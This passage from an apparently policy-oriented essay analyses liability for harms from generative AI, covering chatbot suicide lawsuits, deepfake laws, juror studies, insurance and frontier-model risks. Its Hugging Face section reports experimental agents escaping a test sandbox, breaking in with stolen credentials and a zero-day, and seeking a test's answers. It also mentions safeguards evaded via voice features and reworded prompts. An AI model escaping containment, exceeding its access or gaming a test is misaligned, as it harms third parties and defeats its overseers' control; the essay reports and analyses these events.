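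The conversation logs are much better evidence because they can show that a user named a person he wanted to tell and that the chatbot advised against it. In California, a plaintiff has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death, but it need not be the only cause. OpenAI says that Adam Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT. That makes other causes plausible, but ChatGPT's design may also have been especially dangerous for someone like him.

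ChatGPT could prevent more suicides than it causes and still be defective. Car brakes save many lives, but that doesn't excuse a manufacturer for leaving a known fault in some brakes.

### Misuse, terms of service and free choice

In November 2025 OpenAI argued that Adam's own misuse had caused or contributed to his death. Its terms did not allow people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, or anyone to evade its safeguards. OpenAI also pointed out that the terms tell users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth.

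Misuse is a good defence when the company couldn't have expected it. But a company whose product is popular for homework can expect teenagers to use it without asking their parents, and some distressed users to claim they are writing a story. If both sides are at fault, a Californian jury can reduce the damages instead of denying them. If the Raines' loss were $10m and the jury put 40 per cent of the fault on Adam, his parents would recover $6m.

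Terms of service give developers weaker protection. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and Garcia disclaimed any contract Sewell had made. A woman murdered by a user may never have agreed to any terms.

The free-speech defence has better support in older cases. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The songs addressed the public at large, and the court didn't think Osbourne could have foreseen this death. But in 1975 the state's Supreme Court had upheld a verdict against a radio station that offered prizes to the first listener to find its disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court rejected the station's First Amendment defence.

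A chatbot is more like the radio station in that its messages can urge a particular person to act immediately. The user may also have described his plans to it, giving it information that Osbourne lacked. Courts could therefore allow some of these claims even if they decide that generated text is speech. The speech defence is stronger for a factual answer that the user could have found in a library.

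The radio case also bears on the argument that the user's own choice broke the chain of causation. The teenagers chose to speed, but the contest made it likely that someone would. Courts have traditionally been more reluctant to hold others liable for a suicide, which they often treat as a deliberate act that breaks that chain. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. The argument about choice therefore depends heavily on whether a chatbot developer owes its users such a duty, which no appeals court has decided.

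### What AB 316 rules out

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The rule applies to businesses that use the system as well as to its developer.

The law doesn't make any of them strictly liable. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. OpenAI couldn't defend itself against the Raines by arguing that ChatGPT produced its words autonomously, but it could argue that reasonable testing couldn't have predicted them. These arguments are similar, so judges will have to decide when evidence that a model behaved unpredictably amounts to the banned defence.

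The law also doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between a developer, an adapter and a deployer, or whether a chatbot is a product. The law may not apply to deaths before 2026. Its wording concerns harm to the plaintiff, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover a suit the state brings for the public. Whether the law covers such a suit may not matter in the Hugging Face case, because California already alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing.

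### What the companies changed, and why

Both companies made changes while under several kinds of pressure at once.

| Date | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, with wide press coverage | Character.AI announces tighter content limits for minors and reminders about time spent |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s |
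| August to September 2025 | The Raines sue on 26 August; the Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies on 11 September | OpenAI promises parental controls on 26 August and launches them on 29 September |
| October to November 2025 | California enacts a chatbot safety law on 13 October; senators propose banning AI companions for minors on 28 October | Character.AI announces on 29 October that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
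| January 2026 | California's safety law takes effect | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages to apply protections for teenagers |

OpenAI's parental controls offer the best case for crediting liability with a safety improvement. The company promised them on the day the Raines sued, more than two weeks before the Federal Trade Commission announced its inquiry. But newspapers reported Adam's death the same day, and OpenAI may already have been working on the controls. The suit probably led the company to release them sooner, partly because it gave reporters a detailed account of what had happened.

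Liability had less to do with Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. The company announced the ban a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but one day after the senators' proposal. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits still contributed indirectly, because bereaved parents went on to testify in support of new laws. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

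California's safety law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A company that changes its product to comply is therefore responding to both the regulation and the threat of lawsuits.

Evidence that the changes made users safer is much weaker. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model followed its guidelines in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines and ran the test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate gave 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to an older and a newer OpenAI model. It judged 52 of the older model's answers harmful and 63 of the newer one's. The difference could be due to chance. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used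 its service for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and had missed a later update.

Outside checks of Character.AI were also discouraging. Harrison Dupré reports in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* that journalists found chatbots devoted to self-harm and eating disorders weeks after Garcia's suit became public, and that researchers later got around the safeguards with the app's voice feature. These checks came before the company banned open-ended chats for minors, so they don't show whether the ban works, which depends mostly on how many teenagers can pass as adults.

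None of these outside tests shows safer behaviour after a lawsuit. In a better test, researchers would pose as teenagers and repeat the same multi-day conversations every few months. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a test of single prompts would miss that.

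## Which placements changed behaviour

OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products after families sued, but no outside test has shown that users became safer. The effects of most attempts to make somebody liable for AI-generated content are similarly uncertain, because company announcements can be dated but nobody can count the images that people decided not to make.

In the last column of the table, "measured" means someone outside the company counted the change, and "company report" means the company supplied the information. "Timing" means the main evidence of cause and effect is the order of events.

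| Party made liable | What changed | Delay | Displacement | Cost to lawful uses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of model, service and network (Grok on X) | People in minimal attire fell from over half of sampled images to about 10% | Three weeks after the edit button appeared | Guides to workarounds circulated; effect unknown | Non-subscribers lost image tools on X | Measured fall; cause from timing |
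| Deployer (Minnesota) | xAI disabled nudification in the state | Within five weeks of the start date | Unknown | xAI says users lost lawful edits | Company report |
| Prompter and adapter (CSAM) | More reports and arrests; no known fall in offending | Unknown | Unknown; home use is hidden | Researchers may avoid safety tests | Weak, because counts depend on detection |
| Distributor (Take It Down Act) | 15 of 16 services checked had a way to report fake nudes | By the deadline, a year after signing | Posts rose in parts of three forums | False reports may remove lawful pictures | Measured for forms, not removals |
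| Suppliers (app stores, payment firms) | Apple removed three of eight named apps; Civitai banned models of real people | Unclear; Apple had 28 days | Users put over 5,000 banned models on another site | Game shops removed or hid legal adult games | Company reports; measured displacement |
| Viewer (South Korea) | Recorded deepfake cases fell 27% in 2026 | Over a year | More videos reached the regulator | Witnesses may fear reporting | Measured fall; cause unknown |
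| AI company as copier (copyright) | Filters, licences and a new policy for Sora | Three days for Sora; often months elsewhere | Reworded prompts get past filters | Udio users lost downloads; filters may block parody | Public changes; cause from timing |
| Chatbot developer (injury suits) | Parental controls; Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors | 34 days for the controls; a year for the ban | Unknown; minors can pass as adults | Minors lost harmless chats too | Company reports; cause from timing |

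No row shows both a measured fall in harm and good evidence that liability caused it. Grok comes closest, but X faced possible fines, national bans and bad publicity at once, which makes the effect of liability hard to isolate.

### Are companies quicker than individuals?

OpenAI changed its policy for Sora three days after launch, and X restricted image editing about two weeks after adding a button for it. In South Korea, recorded cases rose for a year after viewing became a crime, then fell. These examples support the claim that companies with money and control of a live service respond faster than individuals.

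Music listeners in France and Sweden are a counterexample, since they seem to have responded quickly to new laws. But the effect in Sweden soon faded, because each person could go back to sharing music. A filter, by contrast, keeps working until the company weakens it or users learn to evade it.

Having assets and control over content isn't enough by itself to make a platform act on reports. In the 2024 audit, X acted on copyright reports but ignored reports of nudity, although it had the same assets and control over the pictures in both cases.

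Companies also appear to respond faster because their responses are easier to see. A fairer test would count the harm itself each week and measure how long each group's count took to reach half of its eventual fall. This would require Korean police to count viewers separately from makers, and companies to let outsiders sample what their models produce.

### Threats before judgments

Almost every change in the table came before a court had ruled against the company. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office dates the state's law to 7 May, which gave xAI 86 days before penalties began. Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* quotes the company as saying it would have "no practical choice but to restrict" image editing from 1 August. xAI had a reason to exaggerate the law's effects because it was challenging the law, but it did then change the product.

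Threats worked less well on people who could hide. Advertisers kept promoting nudification tools on Meta's platforms after Meta sued one of them. But X operates openly, and it too kept selling image editing to subscribers while governments threatened it. Minnesota probably had more effect because it had fixed the size of the penalty and the date it would start. The evidence is selective, since companies that ignore a threat seldom announce it.

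The appeals court's injunction of 2 October is a useful test of whether fear of the fines caused the August change. xAI's logs could show how Grok answered similar requests from Minnesota and Wisconsin before August, in September and after the injunction.

### Moving to other sites and downloaded models

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three forums after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. For each forum, the researchers used traffic in ordinary pornography sections to predict how the deepfake section would have grown without those events, then compared the prediction with actual growth up to the end of September.

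One forum had about 737 more deepfake posts a week than predicted, and 111 more new contributors. 4chan's board for adult requests had about 3,294 more posts a week than predicted. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86 per cent were requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends and classmates. The third site had 103 more posts a week tagged as AI-generated, but no significant change in the number tagged as fakes or celebrities.

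The increases don't prove that people moved from MrDeepfakes. The first forum's rise began in March, before either event. Image generators also improved during the year, which would increase deepfakes much more than ordinary pornography, so the predictions may have been too low. Platforms had no duty to remove anything until May 2026. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that a new law and the loss of a well-known site didn't produce a lasting fall on these forums. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

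None of this shows that pressure on hosted services moves users to downloaded models. The best support for that claim is that models banned from Civitai were moved to Hugging Face. People can run these models at home, but nobody knows how many did. James Strahler, the Ohio offender, had so many web-based tools on his phone that he hardly needed to download a model. When Britain blocked pirate sites, most of the lost visits didn't move to other pirate sites.

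Police could record which model made the images on each device they seize, which would help test whether restricting hosted services leads people to switch to downloaded models. The claim would be much stronger if the share of images made with downloaded models rose after a restriction and didn't rise in a similar country without one.

### Lawful content

According to MPR News (2026), xAI warned that Minnesota users would lose satirical images, restored or animated family photographs and other creative projects, but this was a litigant's prediction. Firmer evidence that lawful content can be lost comes from Steam and itch.io, which removed or hid adult games, most of them legal, after pressure on payment firms. Apple's response to San Francisco is evidence against such broad removal, since it contacted the developers of some apps instead of deleting them all.

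A company that tightens its filter to stop more abuse might block too many lawful requests. Suppose a service gets a million editing requests, of which 10,000 are abusive, and its filter stops 90 per cent of the abusive requests and 2 per cent of the lawful ones. A stricter setting that stopped 99 per cent of abusive requests and 10 per cent of lawful ones would block 900 more abusive requests and 79,200 more lawful ones.

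If each lawful edit earns five cents, the stricter setting costs the company $3,960 in lost revenue. With a $500,000 penalty and a one-in-100 chance of detection, it saves $4.5m in expected penalties. The stricter setting would still be worthwhile if the expected penalty were only $5 an image. The company loses little when it refuses a lawful request, although it may lose more if annoyed customers leave. A rule that excuses a company with a reasonable filter removes most of the incentive to choose the stricter setting.

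Researchers could measure how often this happens by sending the same lawful requests, such as to restore a faded family photo or make an image of a shirtless governor, from Minnesota and a neighbouring state. To study removal rules, they would need platforms to publish removal figures, which the Take It Down Act doesn't require.

### The case for suing developers

*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) makes the most direct academic argument for moving liability to AI companies. It argues that suing users is futile because there are too many of them and most are anonymous, abroad or teenagers with no money, and that platforms cannot be held liable while section 230 stands. It therefore proposes using product liability against the companies that develop and deploy image generators.

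Under their proposal, a tool is defective if people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people instantly and untraceably. A safe tool would record who made a sexual image, for example through registered accounts and a hidden watermark. It would also keep identifiable people out of such images, perhaps by accepting only text prompts, not photos. A company that took these steps wouldn't be liable even if somebody got past them. This is much more lenient than Minnesota's law and would answer xAI's complaint that good safeguards give it no protection.

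A victim could claim her losses or the company's profits. The profits could mean only the money the company saved by leaving out safeguards, or everything it earned from the unsafe product. In the earlier worked example, the savings would be $2m a year and the total earnings $4m.

Courts may resist this theory, because product liability usually requires a physical injury and because a user made the picture. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reply that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable even if a child fires it. They also think courts can compensate emotional harm here without inviting endless claims, since each victim can show that her own image was used. Hayek (2026), in *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk’s xAI, Alleging Grok Generated Sexually Explicit Images*, describes a suit close to this theory, in which the plaintiffs allege that xAI knowingly designed Grok to allow such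 pictures.

They dismiss platform liability too quickly and may expect too much from traceability. The Take It Down Act imposed a duty on platforms without repealing section 230, although victims can't sue under the Act. Many people asked Grok for sexualised pictures in public replies from their own X accounts, so being traceable evidently didn't deter them. Keeping real people out of the pictures would probably matter more than traceability.

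But the best objection concerns open-weight models. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet its duty by releasing a model under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards. Such a licence costs almost nothing, and someone using a pseudonym can ignore it. The victim then couldn't hold the developer liable or find the person who removed the safeguards, which is the problem Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues set out to solve.

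One skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for thousands of others, who then only have to find and run the file. The argument that removal takes skill, and that even a small obstacle will stop most casual users, underestimates how easily adapters share their work. How serious this problem is depends on how many casual users are willing to do that, and nobody has measured the number.

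### How mock jurors divided the fault

If victims sue developers, juries will often have to divide the fault between a company and a user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how 199 Americans recruited online would do this. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping call, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deleted database. In all four, the AI's developer was also its deployer.

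Participants first divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the points again.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), the victim or the user ended up with more blame. Their shares would have stayed the same if the company had taken on all the AI's points. Some participants may have scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but the victim or user got more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent).

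In the last stage, a third of participants learned rules under which payments change gradually with fault. The others each learned one rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability, where a company with 1 per cent of the fault can owe the whole award. This tested whether jurors would adjust their findings of fact to help the victim. The rules had these estimated effects on the share of judgments on the victim's side of the threshold.

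| Rule | Effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any defendant at fault can owe everything | +0.6 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| Only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can owe everything | +6.8 | −1.3 to 14.9 |
| A victim with any fault gets nothing | +2.2 | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| A victim with at least 50% of the fault gets nothing | +4.7 | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| All four together | +3.9 | 0.3 to 7.6 |

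So jurors may bend the facts a little, but a large effect from ordinary joint and several liability looks unlikely.

Real juries could behave differently. These participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided alone, without lawyers or witnesses. Everyone heard that the AI couldn't be at fault, so there was no comparison group to show how much their answers would have changed if they had only reconsidered the case. The cases also involved accidents, and a jury would probably blame a man who deliberately made a fake nude far more than a careless editor who uploaded a friend's novel.

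### When the prompter has no money

Three participants in the manuscript case each began by assigning 10 points of fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Each then reallocated the AI's points differently. The table shows what the victim of a $100,000 loss would collect if the user had no money.

| Final fault: victim, company, user | Each defendant pays only its share | Joint and several liability | Joint and several only at 51% or more |
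|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12, 47, 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

When each defendant pays only its own share, every percentage point of fault that moves from the company to the user costs the victim $1,000. Joint and several liability makes the company cover the user's share, so only the victim's own fault reduces the award. The 51 per cent rule gives the same protection until the company's fault falls below the threshold. From the first row to the second, the company's fault falls by eight points and the victim receives $43,000 less.

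Ordinary joint and several liability can be harsh on a company that was barely at fault. If the jury assigned the company 1% of the fault and the user 99%, the company would have to pay the full $100,000. If the jury assigned the company no fault, the victim would collect nothing under any of these rules.

Some states soften this result by dividing an insolvent person's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. The company in the second row would then pay 47/59 of the loss, or about $79,700.

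Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability only for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect a careful company with a good filter, but it wouldn't help a victim whom the jury blames instead of the AI. Nevada and Oregon keep joint and several liability for some releases of toxic substances. The EU's new product liability directive, which treats software as a product, applies it to companies liable for the same damage.

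### Contracts that move the cost

A contract can shift the loss from the company a court holds liable to another company. Suppose a victim wins $100,000 from the maker of a small app that runs on another company's model. If the model's developer has promised to cover such claims, the developer pays and has a reason to improve the model, even though the court held only the app's maker liable. Microsoft has made its business customers this kind of promise for copyright claims.

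The cost can also move towards the prompter. If the law makes the developer liable, the developer's contract may require the app to reimburse it. But an app with only $20,000 can't reimburse more than that, so the developer still bears $80,000 of a $100,000 loss. Likewise, xAI's claim against Terry Harwood can recover only what Harwood can pay.

A contract can shift the cost only if the parties agreed to it, a court is willing to enforce it, and whoever promised to pay has the money. The promise may also have conditions, as Microsoft's does. A contract between two companies generally can't take away the victim's own claim. It also can't transfer a prison sentence, and courts often refuse to enforce promises to cover criminal fines.

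Nguyen and colleagues suggest leaving the division between developers and deployers largely to such contracts, since both are usually corporations that can negotiate. This is reasonable for Microsoft and OpenAI, but the one-person business behind a face-swapping app probably has to accept whatever terms the developer offers. Colorado has chosen a legal rule for certain discrimination claims over automated decisions. From January 2027, courts hearing these claims will divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

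## Harms from frontier models: cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous agents

The lessons from images and songs apply only partly to harms such as cyberattacks, because the output itself may not show that anyone misused the model. A court dividing the fault for a fake nude can examine the picture. If a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a hospital's computers, the output may be a list of flaws in the hospital's software, which its own security staff could have requested in order to fix them.

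### What makes these harms different

Many dangerous answers about computers or biology are also useful. If a deployer refuses every question about software flaws, some flaws will go unfixed, whereas almost nothing of value is lost when it refuses to undress women in photos. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. Few people would want the developer to be liable for that theft.

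The harm also comes long after the model's output. An attacker who has a list of software flaws must still choose a target, write or adapt code, and get past a hospital's defences before any wards close. The developer can point to each of these steps to argue that someone else caused the damage. Platforms have no picture to remove, and the attacker may never need a payment firm.

Investigators cannot tell from a stolen patient database whether the thief used an AI model, or which one. A company that hosts a model may have a record of the conversation, but investigators have to know which company to ask. If the thief ran the model on their own computer, no one else has a record of its use.

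The losses could also exceed what any company can pay, so the judgment-proof problem, discussed earlier for prompters with no money, could apply to even the richest developers. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. One has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but has the same chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so only a negligence rule, under which developers that take reasonable care avoid liability, gives it a financial reason to choose the safer release.

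As in the content cases, a company that runs a model sees each request, so it can refuse any of them, keep records and close accounts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI, AI models caused harm that no prompter wanted. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the models found a flaw on 9 July in outside software that linked the environment to the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, which counted about 17,000 actions in the attack. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

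Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

The researchers who set the test were the closest thing to a prompter, but they presumably wanted the agents to solve it, not steal the answers. OpenAI chose the models and controlled the environment, so it could probably have prevented the attack more easily than anyone else. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Ballard Spahr, Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards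 that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access. A problem shared by other labs is a good reason to regulate them all, but it does little to excuse OpenAI.

If Hugging Face sued, it would probably be claiming mostly financial losses, such as the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems. American negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in limited circumstances, so Hugging Face might recover little even if it proved that OpenAI was careless. Product liability probably wouldn't help, because OpenAI hadn't sold or released the models.

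Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that fit this case well. Developers would have a duty to take care that their agents don't do anything that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it. If an agent did such a thing, a jury could infer from that alone, without expert evidence, that the developer was careless. California's AB 316 already stops a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Blycha, Myint and colleagues add in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that after so many published incidents, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

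Criminal law fits less well, because hacking offences usually require someone to intend the intrusion. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a case for strict criminal liability when developers create agents that endanger whole societies, similar to the liability of chemical companies that pollute rivers. Such a rule would go much further than Britain's approach, which does not criminalise developers whose models offenders misuse to make abuse images. It would also punish a company that had taken every known precaution, and the paper acknowledges that researchers may already be trying hard to meet high safety standards.

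### Weil's charge for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way of governing frontier AI. He says developers create risks for other people and should be strictly liable for them, as American companies already are when they blast with dynamite.

But a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe, and a bad enough one might leave no working court. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident suggests that a much larger one could have happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which divided among the 100 participants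 gives each another $20 million in punitive damages.

In an example with invented numbers, Hugging Face might prove $5m of losses, and a jury might find that the test had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Under this approach, OpenAI would owe $10m on top of the $5m. If the jury believed an expert who put the chance at one in 1,000, the extra amount would be $100m. Nobody can estimate such chances well. Weil replies that any safety rule depends at least implicitly on a similar estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed.

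American courts would also have to change their rules on punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness, and rarely allow awards as large as the one in Weil's example, which is 200 times the participants' own losses. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could make the change.

A bigger problem is that the scheme depends on warning accidents. The $2 billion award matches the risk only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion. In an online discussion of his proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He proposes setting damages according to how closely the two risks are linked, so that a company pays most for failures whose prevention would also prevent a disaster.

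The Hugging Face case partly supports Weil, because it shows that accidents that serve as warnings do happen. But according to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it later acknowledged to investigators. Many of these incidents may have injured no one outside the company who could sue, and a company facing punitive damages for near misses would have even more reason not to disclose them.

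### Negligence and the decision to release

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because a general-purpose model benefits many people who never pay its developer. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot about the safe dose of a medicine. Each answer is worth $2 to the person who asks and earns the company one cent. One person misuses the answer and does $1m of harm. The answers are worth giving because they provide $2m of benefit, but under strict liability the company earns $10,000, pays $1m and stops answering. Under negligence, it can keep answering if doing so is reasonable.

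Weil would solve this with subsidies for beneficial AI. But a general $5m grant wouldn't change the company's decision, because the company would keep the money whether or not it answered medical questions. As Ramakrishnan points out, the government would have to subsidise particular answers, which hardly seems practical.

Weil objects to negligence mainly because it requires only established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so a company could take every customary precaution, cause a disaster and owe nothing. It would also have little reason to invent better precautions. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. He cites a British judge who reasoned in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they shouldn't play there.

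That is right in principle, but I suspect most juries would find it hard to decide that a company shouldn't have released a model that millions of people use. They could more easily apply a definite standard, such as the company's own safety policy or what its rivals do. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. This would reward companies for copying the most careful lab, but it wouldn't help if every lab had omitted the same precaution.

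### Making deployers and users pay

Others argue that whoever puts a model to use should be liable, not the company that trained it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that only particular applications should create liability. That year, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it told a customer. According to Law & More's *AI-generated content*, Dutch law similarly makes the business that chose to use the AI bear the loss first, and that business can recover the loss from its supplier only if their contract allows it or the product was defective.

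This works well when the business can control the risk. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers can limit each payment to $1,000. But it may not know that the model sometimes gets around such limits, while the developer may have seen this in tests. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), based on research that Microsoft helped to fund, finds that developers know how their models fail, users know what they will use them for, and nobody sees the whole system. It proposes keeping the main responsibility on the regulated business that uses the agent, and giving developers and intermediaries duties that match what they know and control.

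Ramakrishnan calls complete protection for developers indefensible. In the hospital case, it would mean that victims could sue only the attacker, whom the police may never find. In the Hugging Face case, it would protect OpenAI only if the law treated OpenAI solely as a developer, even though it was also running the agents. A rule for deployers could cover accidents inside a lab if it defined a deployer as anyone who runs a model, not just anyone who sells access to one.

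### Checks before release

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that liability couldn't be the main safeguard. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and to let independent experts or officials check their work.

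One reason is that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon and finds that it can, the results may later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. Liability can also make a company in trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and expects to lose a $30 billion case in two years. It will go bankrupt unless it makes a lot of money quickly, so it may rush out a risky new model. If that model causes another disaster, the owners lose little more, because the company was already likely to go bankrupt.

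Weil objects that officials understand frontier models less well than the labs do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too weak. Rules also tend to require known precautions rather than encourage new ones. This objection is reasonable against technical rules that specify how a company must build a model, but less persuasive against a duty to test for dangerous abilities and let an outsider check the results, because the outsider would learn from the lab.

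The US government already controls some releases informally. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, and OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Alan Rozenshtein, a Lawfare editor, called this a kill switch for frontier models and said it has serious due-process problems. Delaying a release also doesn't stop a company from running the model itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

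### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A company that couldn't persuade an insurer or its own investors to cover the risk couldn't deploy the model. If the law required $1 billion of cover and an insurer thought there was a one-in-200 chance each year of paying it all, the company would pay a premium of at least $5 million a year before anyone was hurt. The insurer could charge less if an inspection found that the company's test environment was secure.

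There is some precedent for insurers improving safety. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* recounts how insurers grew nervous about cyber insurance in the 2010s because they couldn't assess the risk, and how precautions such as multi-factor authentication then became standard. But it describes insurers moving away from covering AI. In a post from the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of one of the start-ups that now offer AI insurance asks whether insurers will reduce harm or merely use legal manoeuvres to protect their customers from liability.

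Insurers have few past AI accidents to estimate the risk from, and no insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules modeled on those for nuclear power. The developer would be strictly liable for the worst accidents, up to a cap set by law, and no other company would be liable for them. Insurers could then cover a known maximum without insuring every company in the supply chain against the same accident.

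The paper answers the concern that a liability cap would invite recklessness by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power because engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the largest risks too. His punitive damages might achieve this, but they would make the insurance harder to sell, since an insurer would have to predict both the accidents and juries' judgments about what might have happened.

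Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian advisory group that requiring insurance without changing liability won't make companies bear the costs they cause, because insurers charge only for claims they expect to pay.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Blycha and colleagues note that this depends partly on foreseeable uses and on the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

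The directive also covers components. If a hospital uses a scheduling agent built on another company's model, and a defect in the model makes the agent dangerous, an injured patient can sue both the agent's developer and the model's developer and collect the whole loss from either. Anyone who substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

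Its rules on evidence may matter more in practice. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. These rules resemble Ramakrishnan's proposal for malfunctioning models.

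A manufacturer still usually has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. When a model behaves in ways that no existing test can predict, this defence leaves much the same gap that worries Weil about negligence.

The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and OpenAI had not marketed the models. The hospital couldn't claim either, but a patient injured in the attack could. The developer couldn't reduce its liability to the patient just because a criminal had also contributed to the injury. But the patient would have to persuade a court that a model is defective if it explains a software flaw to someone who asks.

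The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Companies harmed by AI therefore depend mostly on national law. According to Law & More, a breach of the AI Act can help them argue that the defendant was careless.

### American duties and bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety policies and to report serious incidents to the state. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue.

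| Measure | Who could enforce it | What a developer could owe | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured individuals | Their full covered losses | Applies to products marketed after 9 December |
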